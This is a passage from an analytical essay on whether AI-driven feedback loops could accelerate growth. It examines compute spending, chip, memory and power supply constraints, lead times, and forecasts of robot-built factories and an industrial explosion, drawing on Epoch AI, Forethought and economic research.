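If tripling training compute adds seven points of capability, 1 percent more adds about 0.065 points. If compute makes up two thirds of research inputs, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and *r* is 1, 1 percent more research compute adds about 0.043 points through better algorithms. Leaving out data, the condition holds if one point of capability raises spending on compute by about 4 percent.

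A successful AI company may exceed this. Cunningham and colleagues cite data showing that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 took more than a year. Even if revenue only tripled in that time, it grew 7 percent per point.

If 4 percent per point held for a whole economy, the same 16 points would have raised GDP by more than 80 percent, and nothing close to that has happened. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

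The estimate for a company is probably too favorable, because some revenue growth comes from more people hearing about a product and companies learning how to use it, not from better AI. And the 0.6 value for the core loop relies on productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported. Still, the gap between 7 percent and roughly nothing is so large that better data would be unlikely to close it.

A single company, unlike the world as a whole, can grow by taking a larger share of the chips that already exist. Suppose ten AI companies own 100,000 chips each, and one becomes much more successful. It can double its chips, and if it bought out all its competitors, it could have ten times as many. But if the factories make no more chips than before, the total is still one million. The successful company's progress may speed up a great deal while the world's supply of AI researchers stays the same.

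If all ten companies double their budgets and the supply of chips does not change, they will mostly pay higher prices. Chip designers and manufacturers will receive that money and could use it to expand. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have covered everything TSMC spent on plant and equipment over the previous three years. Evidently, something other than a shortage of money kept TSMC from building more factories.

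TSMC may have good reasons to be cautious, because a factory that opens after a boom has ended can lose a lot of money. The company will expand only if it expects demand to last. More AI revenue raises chip production partly by changing that expectation, which can take much longer than placing an order.

### Investors and the length of each round

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund their spending largely through outside investment, which depends more on investors' expectations than on current sales. The economic loop can therefore run faster than revenue alone would allow, but a model that disappoints investors could slow the loop even if it brought in more revenue than its predecessor.

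Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to proceed in steps. They might pay for a tenfold increase in compute and look at the results before deciding on the next one, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

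A thousandfold increase takes three tenfold steps. If it takes one year to build the chips and data centers for a step and see how well the resulting AI sells, the three steps take three years. If each step takes two years because the projects are larger, the total is six years. The time per step is the generation time of the economic loop, and Epoch AI expects it to get longer as projects grow.

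### The cost of building quickly

*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, describes in more detail how money becomes compute. A single imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips and the plants that make them, chip research, software research, and other capital. More compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and more work on each, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

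Epoch AI does not assume that compute grows in proportion to spending. The faster the stock of chips expands, the more each additional chip costs, because of bottlenecks in the supply chain. If *z* is the number of new chips per year relative to the existing stock, then the cost of a new chip, compared with the cost of a small order, is:

> cost per chip = [(1 + *a* × *z*)^*χ* − 1] / (*χ* × *a* × *z*)

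The parameter *a* sets how soon the bottlenecks appear, and *χ* sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of *χ* above 2. If *χ* is 3 and *a* is one year, increasing the stock of chips by half costs about 1.6 times the normal price per new chip. Doubling the stock costs 2.3 times the normal price per new chip, and tripling it costs 4.3 times. Tripling the stock requires twice as many new chips as doubling it, but costs almost four times as much in total.

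Some of these purchases only keep the stock from shrinking. Epoch AI assumes that about 30 percent of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete every year. At that rate, the company in the running example would have to buy about 30,000 chips a year to keep its stock at 100,000.

These costs slow the economic loop but don't necessarily stop it from accelerating. When the stock of chips grows very fast and *χ* is 3, spending eight times as much relative to the existing stock roughly doubles the growth rate. As long as spending keeps growing faster than the stock, the growth rate keeps rising, though more slowly than it would without these costs. Adding chips more slowly reduces the costs, but it doesn't remove the effect of a fixed workforce, which is that each further increase in chip production takes a larger percentage increase in plant than it would if the workforce grew too.

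*GATE* also has no separate chip workforce. When AI takes over people's tasks, the model assumes either that they can move freely to other tasks or that they can't move at all. But workers in the model produce general output, which the planner turns into compute. The model's rising costs could represent a shortage of trained workers as well as machines. If so, the shortage can be overcome with time.

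Even with these costs, automation in *GATE* gradually turns labor into an accumulable input, since the planner can pay for more AI workers just as it pays for more machines. Once AI does all tasks, growth approaches a steady rate rather than becoming hyperbolic. This isn't evidence against an explosion, because Epoch AI left out an important cause of one, AI's improvement of general productivity. The model therefore has nothing like the *f*_A term in Davidson and colleagues' condition. Epoch AI explains that including this effect would often have produced hyperbolic growth and infinite future consumption, which the planner's calculations cannot easily handle. It warns that the model may therefore be too conservative.

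The model may be too optimistic in other ways. Its planner invests for everyone's benefit and normally knows in advance how much compute each stage of automation requires. Real companies know less, compete with each other and receive only part of the benefit of their research. *GATE* has optional settings that reduce investment to account for uncertainty and for this partial benefit, but none for competition.

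Epoch AI also includes a physical limit on compute, based on the heat computers give off. If the most efficient conventional chips used 1 percent of the solar energy that reaches Earth, they could do as much computing as about seven quadrillion of Nvidia's H100 chips. The economic loop would reach other limits long before this one.

### When AI spending is a large part of output

The planner in *GATE* can't spend more than the world produces. AI companies have been able to ignore this limit because they started small. If AI spending starts at 2 percent of total output and triples every year while output hardly changes, it reaches 6 percent after one year, 18 percent after two and 54 percent after three, so it can't triple a fourth time.

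Spending is already large enough to affect national statistics. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* compared US spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment with its earlier trend. The extra spending made the $30 trillion US economy about 0.2 to 0.3 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025, which is probably an underestimate, according to The Overshoot. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects industry-wide infrastructure spending to reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", as quoted in a 2026 working paper by Jonathan Wachter and colleagues. Three trillion dollars would be a tenth of the 2025 US economy.

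AI companies can raise money worldwide, so the US economy is not a strict limit on their spending. But AI can't take up all of the world's output, because people also need food, housing and health care, and governments and other industries need to invest. If AI's share of output could reach at most 30 percent, spending could grow 15-fold from a starting share of 2 percent (just under four doublings), but only triple from 10 percent.

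Davidson and colleagues assume that compute grows only as fast as output, so their condition leaves out the gain from AI's rising share of output. The economic loop could therefore be stronger for some years than the condition implies. This gain will look like a strong feedback loop while it lasts, but it can happen only once. Afterward, spending on AI can double only when the economy doubles, which takes about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth and about 7 years at 10 percent.

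Productivity may grow too slowly to pay for the research budgets that further progress requires, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues describe as running out of GDP. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a speaker says that compute has been growing about fivefold a year and expects this to slow within about two years.

AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow faster, but only some of the benefit would reach AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them. That additional value does not help the companies buy chips unless they charge more or investors expect them to.

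If spending on compute stayed a constant share of output, better chips and software would still let compute do more each year. Getting many more chips as well would require the economy to grow quickly. The production term in Davidson and colleagues' condition represents this growth, and it is large only if machines do much of the work that people do now, including much of the physical work.

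## How fast chip and power supply can grow

So far, people have expanded the supply of AI chips very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. But it also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which grew roughly sixfold in 2023, has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity can't keep growing faster than sales for long, and a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts its growth over one year at 2.6-fold. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same period, so growth in raw computing speed may understate growth in the supply of AI researchers.

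Part of this growth comes from better chips. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site in Abilene, Texas, planned to hold 400,000 to 500,000 chips for OpenAI in 2026. Raw computing power rises about 160-fold in those four years, because there are about 19 times as many chips and each is about 8 times as fast. The number of chips therefore doubles each year, and every additional chip needs silicon, memory, data center space and electricity.

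Spending has grown more slowly than computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the companies that run the largest cloud data centers have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and total AI capital spending will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at five of these companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they will increasingly need outside money. But Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Suppliers' delivery speed is the more pressing problem.

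### Machines, factories and memory

Lithography machines make chips by printing circuit patterns on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes the machines that use it. ASML shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) describes plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028, which would bring it to roughly 110 machines a year.

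Yearly output would then be 2.5 times its 2025 level. New AI computing capacity has been growing by the same factor every year. ASML already expects its planned output to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. It can partly ease the shortage sooner by upgrading machines chipmakers already own, and its next model will process up to 13 percent more wafers per hour.

TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, has become less cautious about expanding. 金融界's *台积电：人工智能相关需求极其强劲 未来三年资本支出将显著高于过去三年* (2026) reports that in July TSMC raised its investment budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. The company plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and four more in Arizona for $100 billion, though it has given no definite timetable for the Arizona plants. In October, TSMC's management said that demand for AI chips still far exceeded what it could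 supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

Finished processors then go through advanced packaging, which joins them to their memory with very dense wiring. TSMC's main packaging process could handle 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from industry analysts. Capacity therefore grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and almost doubled in 2025. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. This expansion eased it, but TSMC still called capacity tight in July 2026.

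The main bottleneck then moved to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major suppliers are effectively sold out and that the shortage will probably last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and EUV machines at one supplier, SK Hynix. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its older H200. Spending on components for AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

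Producers can't make up for a shortage of memory with extra processors. If they have processors and packaging for 200,000 chips but memory for only 100,000, they can finish 100,000. Production therefore grows only as fast as the supply of the scarcest component, and spending more on the others doesn't increase output until the shortage ends.

Advanced processors may be the next constraint, but their supply for AI can still grow. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. In principle, they could get up to nine times as many by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. The room for growth is smaller in practice, because some of the other wafers become networking chips and general-purpose processors that AI data centers also need.

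### Data centers and electricity

The largest AI data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI estimates that since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). The difference implies that the computing done per watt has improved by about 40 percent a year.

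More efficient chips reduce the need for new power plants but don't eliminate it. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. If it uses 20 gigawatts now, and total computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year while efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, its power use would grow by about 86 percent a year. It would reach roughly 130 gigawatts after three years, about a quarter of average electricity use in the United States. The largest US power plants, which supply 0.1 to 1 gigawatt each, have historically taken two to six years to build, so many of the plants that AI would need in three years would have to be under way already.

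### Which delays more thinking could shorten

The lead times below come mainly from Epoch AI. The last two columns show which work a million AI researchers could speed up and which would still take time.

| Step | Usual time | More research labor could speed up | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of lithography and other chipmaking machines | 12–18 months | Machine design, planning of parts and orders | Making optics and other parts, assembly, testing |
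| Major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years | Layout, finding the causes of faulty chips | Machine delivery, installation, test production |
| New advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | Design, permit applications | Permit decisions, construction, machines |
| Making a chip in an existing factory | About 4 months | Scheduling | Printing and processing the wafer, packaging |
| Data center | 1–2 years, up to 3 for the largest | Design, contracts, scheduling | Construction, electrical equipment, grid connection |
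| Large power plant | 2–3 years if demand speeds things up | Choice of site, engineering, grid studies | Permit decisions, equipment, construction |

Epoch AI estimates that a new chip factory takes four to five years to complete, including design and preparation. Construction alone took about two and a half years for US factories built between 2010 and 2020, so even if AI eliminated every delay before construction, at least half of the time would remain.

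Some of the earlier delay also comes from decisions that AI can't make. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. AI could draft the studies in a day, but officials would still have to check them, the public would have time to object, and opponents could go to court. Governments could speed this up by changing the rules, and Epoch AI expects reviews to cause less delay in the current political climate.

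Usual lead times are often far longer than the physical minimum. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Using a former appliance factory saved much of the construction, but the project still shows how much faster a determined company can work. Other companies could copy some of xAI's methods, but they couldn't all get its priority with suppliers, because a company that pays to be served first makes others wait longer.

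Research could also raise the output of existing equipment. If 80 percent of a factory's chips work, an AI system that eliminated every fault would raise output by 25 percent without a new building. Such gains could arrive within months and would be valuable during a shortage, but a factory can make each of them only once. After that, higher output requires more machines or better-designed ones.

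Even if factories had spare capacity, newly ordered compute would still take four months to manufacture and then a few weeks to three months to install. This delay limits how fast the economic loop can run while these manufacturing methods remain in use.

### Growth from a larger share

Part of the leading AI companies' growth comes from using a larger share of existing chips. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100s.

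The leading AI developers could still take a much larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers, which also include xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, probably used less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and many other applications.

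In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total only triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Quadrupling the total every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly accelerates the whole economy.

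AI chips can likewise take a larger share of the semiconductor industry's output. When US export controls closed the Chinese market to high-bandwidth memory, four American chip designers soon bought nearly all of the supply. But they already accounted for over 90 percent of spending on this memory in 2025, so they can hardly increase their share. More memory for AI now has to come from new production lines, or from lines that currently make other kinds of memory. In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive named rising component prices as one of the pressures on consumer electronics, which suggests that AI's growth is already raising prices for other buyers.

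Companies can also shift their own compute between uses. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that compute for the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if companies devoted more of their compute to training. Training runs can therefore keep growing rapidly while chip production slows, hiding the slowdown until the share of compute used for training stops rising.

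### Forecasts of a slowdown

In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much the growth of compute would slow as rounds of investment take longer. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in a company's compute makes a round about a year longer. If the trend at that time continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Accounting for longer rounds, Epoch AI estimated that this would happen around 2035.

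The slowdown has not yet appeared at the leading companies. Epoch AI's forecast assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's spending on compute has since been growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Growth in chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The rapid growth in spending doesn't refute the forecast, since the longest lead times apply to projects larger than any that companies have finished, and the leading companies have been taking a larger share of the world's compute. But companies have evidently been willing to invest before the results of earlier investments were clear.

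Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a slowdown would affect AI progress. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In their model, a longer time horizon requires more training compute or better algorithms, and finding better algorithms requires compute for experiments. In the long run:

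> doublings of time horizon per year = *e* × (doublings of training compute + *r* × doublings of experimental compute)

Here *e* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises with 1 percent more training compute, and *r* is again the return to research. Whitfill and colleagues use values of about 0.45 for *e* and 0.95 for *r*. If both kinds of compute quadruple every year, which is two doublings, the time horizon doubles about 1.8 times a year, or every seven months. The time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute only doubles every year, the time horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

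One projection uses OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows around 2028. Under those plans, AI would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 percent of the time seven years later than the trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each trained with nearly the same methods throughout. More compute lengthened the time horizon at a fairly steady rate across four orders of magnitude, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. If that leveling off is real, a slowdown would cause even longer delays, and the delay for week-long tasks would rise from two years to seven.

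The forecast depends mostly on an assumption that this test can't check. The model leaves out research labor, which rules out the software loop from the start. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and try a version with human staff, in which halving the growth of compute slows progress by 45 percent instead of 50. But the number of human staff grows slowly, and a sudden supply of millions of AI researchers might matter far more. The forecast therefore applies if labor can't replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies couldn't settle whether it can.

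Recent progress also fits the model less well than earlier progress did. Whitfill and colleagues start from a time horizon that doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, the figure Tadepalli used. For compute to explain the faster pace, it would have had to double about 60 percent more often. OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, no faster than frontier training runs had been growing before. Something besides compute, such as new training methods for reasoning, has probably contributed, so slower compute growth might delay progress less than the model predicts.

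### One, three and ten years

The table gives rough estimates of how far computing capacity could grow without automated construction, as a multiple of today's capacity, under three assumptions about yearly spending. If capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, chips added in that year make up about 62 percent of the total. The estimates also assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year, which is about the historical rate.

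| Yearly spending on new compute | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 1.8 | 4 | 35 |
| Grows by 30 percent a year | 2 | 7 | 290 |
| Grows by 92 percent a year, as needed to continue the recent trend | 2.5 | 16 | 10,000 |

The first year is the easiest to predict because the factories that will make that year's chips already exist or are nearly complete. Capacity will probably double or somewhat more than double. If investors suddenly lost confidence, orders could fall, but capacity would grow by about 80 percent even if spending stayed the same.

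Growth of fourfold to 16-fold seems possible after three years. The high figure would require memory, packaging and electricity all to keep up. The middle row assumes that spending grows at the rate at which ASML plans to expand in 2027 and 2028, and growth of about sevenfold or somewhat more seems most likely. AI systems that were very good at planning and fixing production problems could push growth toward the upper end, though most of the chips would still come from factories that companies have started or are about to start.

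Over ten years, companies would have time to build factories, train workers and develop new suppliers, so lead times matter less than total resources. The recent trend could not continue for that long because it would require spending about $690 trillion a year, several times world output. At the efficiency gains assumed earlier, it would also require about twice as much electricity as the world now uses. Growth of 30 percent a year would bring yearly spending to about $14 trillion, a conceivable but enormous commitment of around a tenth of world output if the economy grows normally. A reasonable range for growth over the decade is therefore 30-fold to 300-fold.

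The ten-year range depends heavily on how quickly chips improve. With constant spending, capacity would grow 12-fold if chips improved by 10 percent a year, but about 180-fold if they improved by 60 percent. The table also leaves out the retirement of old chips, which could lower the ten-year figure for constant spending by about a third. If the company in the running example kept its share of the world's compute and its software didn't improve, the number of its AI researchers would grow from one million to between four and 16 million in three years, and perhaps to between 30 and 300 million in ten.

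## Factories and power plants built by machines

As long as people build the chips, growth in computing capacity will eventually be limited by the economy's total output and the supply of factory workers. The chip-production loop could relax both limits. In the full version Forethought describes, robots mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run the factories. They also build more robots, so factories can increase the supply of labor.

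With a fixed human workforce, 10 times as many factories and as much equipment might make only 2.5 times as many chips. If robots do the work, and their number also grows 10 times, output grows 10 times too. The company in the running example could then go from 100,000 chips to a million, and from one million AI researchers to ten million, without any new ideas. But this growth can sustain itself only if machines can also build the power plants, data centers and chipmaking machines that the extra chips require.

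### How quickly a stock of machines doubles

Take all the robots, factories, mines and power plants together as one stock. Its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large, which depends on how much it produces, how much of that output people reinvest, and how quickly it wears out:

> yearly growth = output per unit of stock × share reinvested − share that wears out

Suppose a stock worth $100 billion produces $80 billion of goods a year, after replacing the materials and energy it uses up, and a tenth of the stock wears out every year.

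| Share of output reinvested | Added in the first year | Worn out | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $80 billion | $10 billion | 70% | 1.3 years |
| Half | $40 billion | $10 billion | 30% | 2.6 years |
| A quarter | $20 billion | $10 billion | 10% | 7.3 years |
| An eighth | $10 billion | $10 billion | 0 | never |

The table assumes that this year's investment starts producing next year. If everything took one year longer to build, growth with full reinvestment would fall from 70 to 45 percent a year, and the stock would double in 1.9 years. With four extra years, growth would fall to 24 percent, and the stock would double in 3.2 years. New advanced chip factories now take four to five years to build, so the chip-production loop may be much slower than one that makes simple machinery.

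### What industrial accounts imply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a real industrial economy could copy itself. Binder uses US input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminum smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. Other tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

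Binder uses these data to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Part 1 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* first assumes that free robots or AIs replace every worker, so only existing factories and machines limit growth. Robots and chips aren't free, but Binder finds that they make up a small fraction of total output, and that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not change the result much.

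With US production methods of 2017, output would double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, the doubling time would be 20 months. This effect is smaller than in the table above, where halving reinvestment doubles the doubling time, perhaps because making consumer goods requires different equipment than making machines.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without people to staff them. Robots would remove that obstacle, and Binder's calculation needs no new technology beyond the AI and robots.

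Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers changes that could speed up growth further. Companies could leave out buildings and services that only human workers need, bring average plants up to the standard of the best ones, and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Each effect is uncertain, and construction delays matter more at higher growth rates.

Electricity production could slow the growth of an automated economy. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a payback time for each sector, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it uses indirectly. The slowest essential sector limits overall growth, so an economy can't keep growing faster than it can add power plants. Binder estimates that doubling would take closer to two years than one if the economy replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear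 plants at today's costs.

These estimates rest on unusually good data about what production requires, but they apply only if machines do all the work. The tables also record purchases, which don't show how long a supplier needs to learn to make the optics for a lithography machine.

Even a doubling every year would be slower than the recent 2.6-fold yearly growth in AI computing capacity. But AI can still draw workers, machines and electricity from the rest of the economy, while Binder's figure covers industry as a whole, which has no such outside source. Machine-built factories would therefore matter less for the next few doublings of the chip supply than for later ones, when AI can no longer increase its share of those resources.

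Growth would also start slowly. In Binder's simulation of the transition, overall production takes several years to double because the economy begins with few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. For the first few years, the new robots would join a construction boom that still depends largely on people.

### From directed workers to self-copying factories

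Researchers use the term "industrial explosion" for very rapid growth in physical production once machines can build more machines. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, divides this growth into three phases.

In the first, AI directs human workers. An inexperienced worker guided by an AI watching through a camera might do installation work that now requires years of training. This could make the existing workforce much more productive and ease the shortage of skilled builders. But it adds no workers, so productivity stops rising once people work about as well as good instructions allow.

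The second phase brings what Forethought calls autonomous replicators, factories in which robots make more robots and more factories. Binder's yearly doubling is a reasonable guide to how fast this phase would grow at first. The third phase is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products atom by atom. Nobody has built a general-purpose factory of this kind.

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling times of a week. The evidence for anything that fast is necessarily indirect. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, covers the fastest-replicating organisms and thermodynamic limits on growth. Some bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, so physics allows self-copying systems much faster than any factory. But bacteria grow on ready-to-use nutrients and don't have to make chips, so they are weak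 evidence about how fast a semiconductor industry could double.

Very short doubling times could not last long. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold using all of the sun's energy. The 100,000-fold increase is about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years at one doubling a year but only four months at one a week. In Forethought's gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, limited by the time it takes to build factories, and speeds up until doublings take months or less.

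### Robots in 2026

The second phase needs robots that can do most industrial jobs, and current robots fall well short of this. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production has been doubling every six months. But most of these robots can't do much useful work, and people buy them mainly for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, many of them for car and electronics plants, and production of these has been doubling only every eight years. Because the arms have proven uses, their slow growth is probably a better guide to factory demand for robots with today's abilities.

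Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Binder argues that robots need better control more than better hardware. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through machines. An AI as skilled as the human operator could use the same equipment. These examples show that machines can do skilled work, but not that they can do most jobs as quickly as human hands.

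Speed might not matter much if robots are cheap. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks. At a tenth of the speed, it would pay for itself in a little over a year, which is still a good investment. This reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that often breaks things or needs rescuing, particularly in a chip factory.

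Denain and Rivière think that if robots did become good enough and demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The tightest constraint is the supply of reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year.

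Final assembly would need few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 construction workers to build the plants and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. Each plant worker would assemble at least 80 robots a year, although many more people would be making the parts. Existing workers could therefore build a large first generation of robots.

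Industry can respond quickly in wartime. During the Second World War, growth in US fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. Part of this growth came from switching car factories to military vehicles rather than building new plants, and it did not come from a self-copying industry. Synthetic rubber production had no comparable plants to convert and took four years to build up from almost nothing.

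Ten million robots working around the clock at human speed would do the work of about 40 million people. Billions of people do physical work, but the chip industry employs only a small part of the population. If companies sent the first robots to chip plants, power plants and their suppliers, the chip-production loop could begin to close long before robots did most other work.

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to build robots, and they assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of human-level AI, which is at or above the top of their range. The difference affects when the loop starts, but under either estimate, years pass between the first capable robot and an industry that mostly builds itself.

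### Why copying machines is not enough for acceleration

Forethought's argument for this loop is that twice as many robots can build twice as many things. It puts the chance that the chip-production loop alone would sustain acceleration at about 80 percent, the highest of the three loops. But if twice as many robots build exactly twice as much, the growth rate stays constant. In the table above, the stock that grows by 70 percent in the first year also grows by 70 percent in the tenth. This is why fully automated production, which has a weight of 1, reaches but does not exceed the threshold in Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth.

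Even this result requires every input to double. Suppose land, which nobody can manufacture, accounts for 10 percent of production, and capital and labor still split the rest 40:60, giving them shares of 0.36 and 0.54. One percent more AI and robot labor raises output by 0.54 percent at first, and reinvestment multiplies this by 1/(1−0.36). The weight of production falls to 0.84, below the threshold, so growth gradually slows.

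The slowdown is gradual. Doubling all the machines on the same land raises output by 87 percent instead of 100. After the stock has grown a thousandfold, each machine produces half as much as it did at the start. In the example, full reinvestment at that point gives 30 percent annual growth instead of 70, and doubling takes 2.6 years.

It is unclear whether 10 percent is the right fixed share for the chip-production loop. Chip factories need little land, but solar power needs a lot, and some materials may become scarce. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 percent of US output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. If the fixed share were 1 percent, a thousandfold expansion would lower output per machine by only 7 percent.

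Better technology can make up for fixed inputs. With a land share of 10 percent, productivity has to rise by about 7 percent each time the number of machines doubles to keep the doubling time constant. If it rises faster, growth accelerates. At the general return to research of 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 25 percent, so AI doing about a third of general research would be enough to keep the doubling time constant. Forethought makes the same point about robots, arguing that if they improve robot technology at all, twice the input yields more than twice the output. Forethought's 80 percent figure therefore depends on research continuing alongside construction.

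Factories that build more factories can provide the growth in chips and power that research alone can't. Automated research is still needed for the improvements that make this growth accelerate instead of holding steady.

### The tasks that people still do

The calculations so far have assumed that machines can do every task. Charles Jones, who set out the standard model of research in 1995, calls the tasks machines can't do "weak links" and thinks they will matter for a long time (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). Desktop computers give each of us about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. Computers do arithmetic almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate.

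Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. They treat production as many tasks that are all essential, with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, below 1. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by this factor:

> gain = [1/(1−*s*)]^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

| Tasks with infinite productivity | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
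|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work, a third of costs | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, perfect automation of half of all paid work would raise output by less than a fifth.

Binder is much more optimistic about the same kind of bottleneck. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Most of the disagreement is about what happens to the workers whom machines replace.

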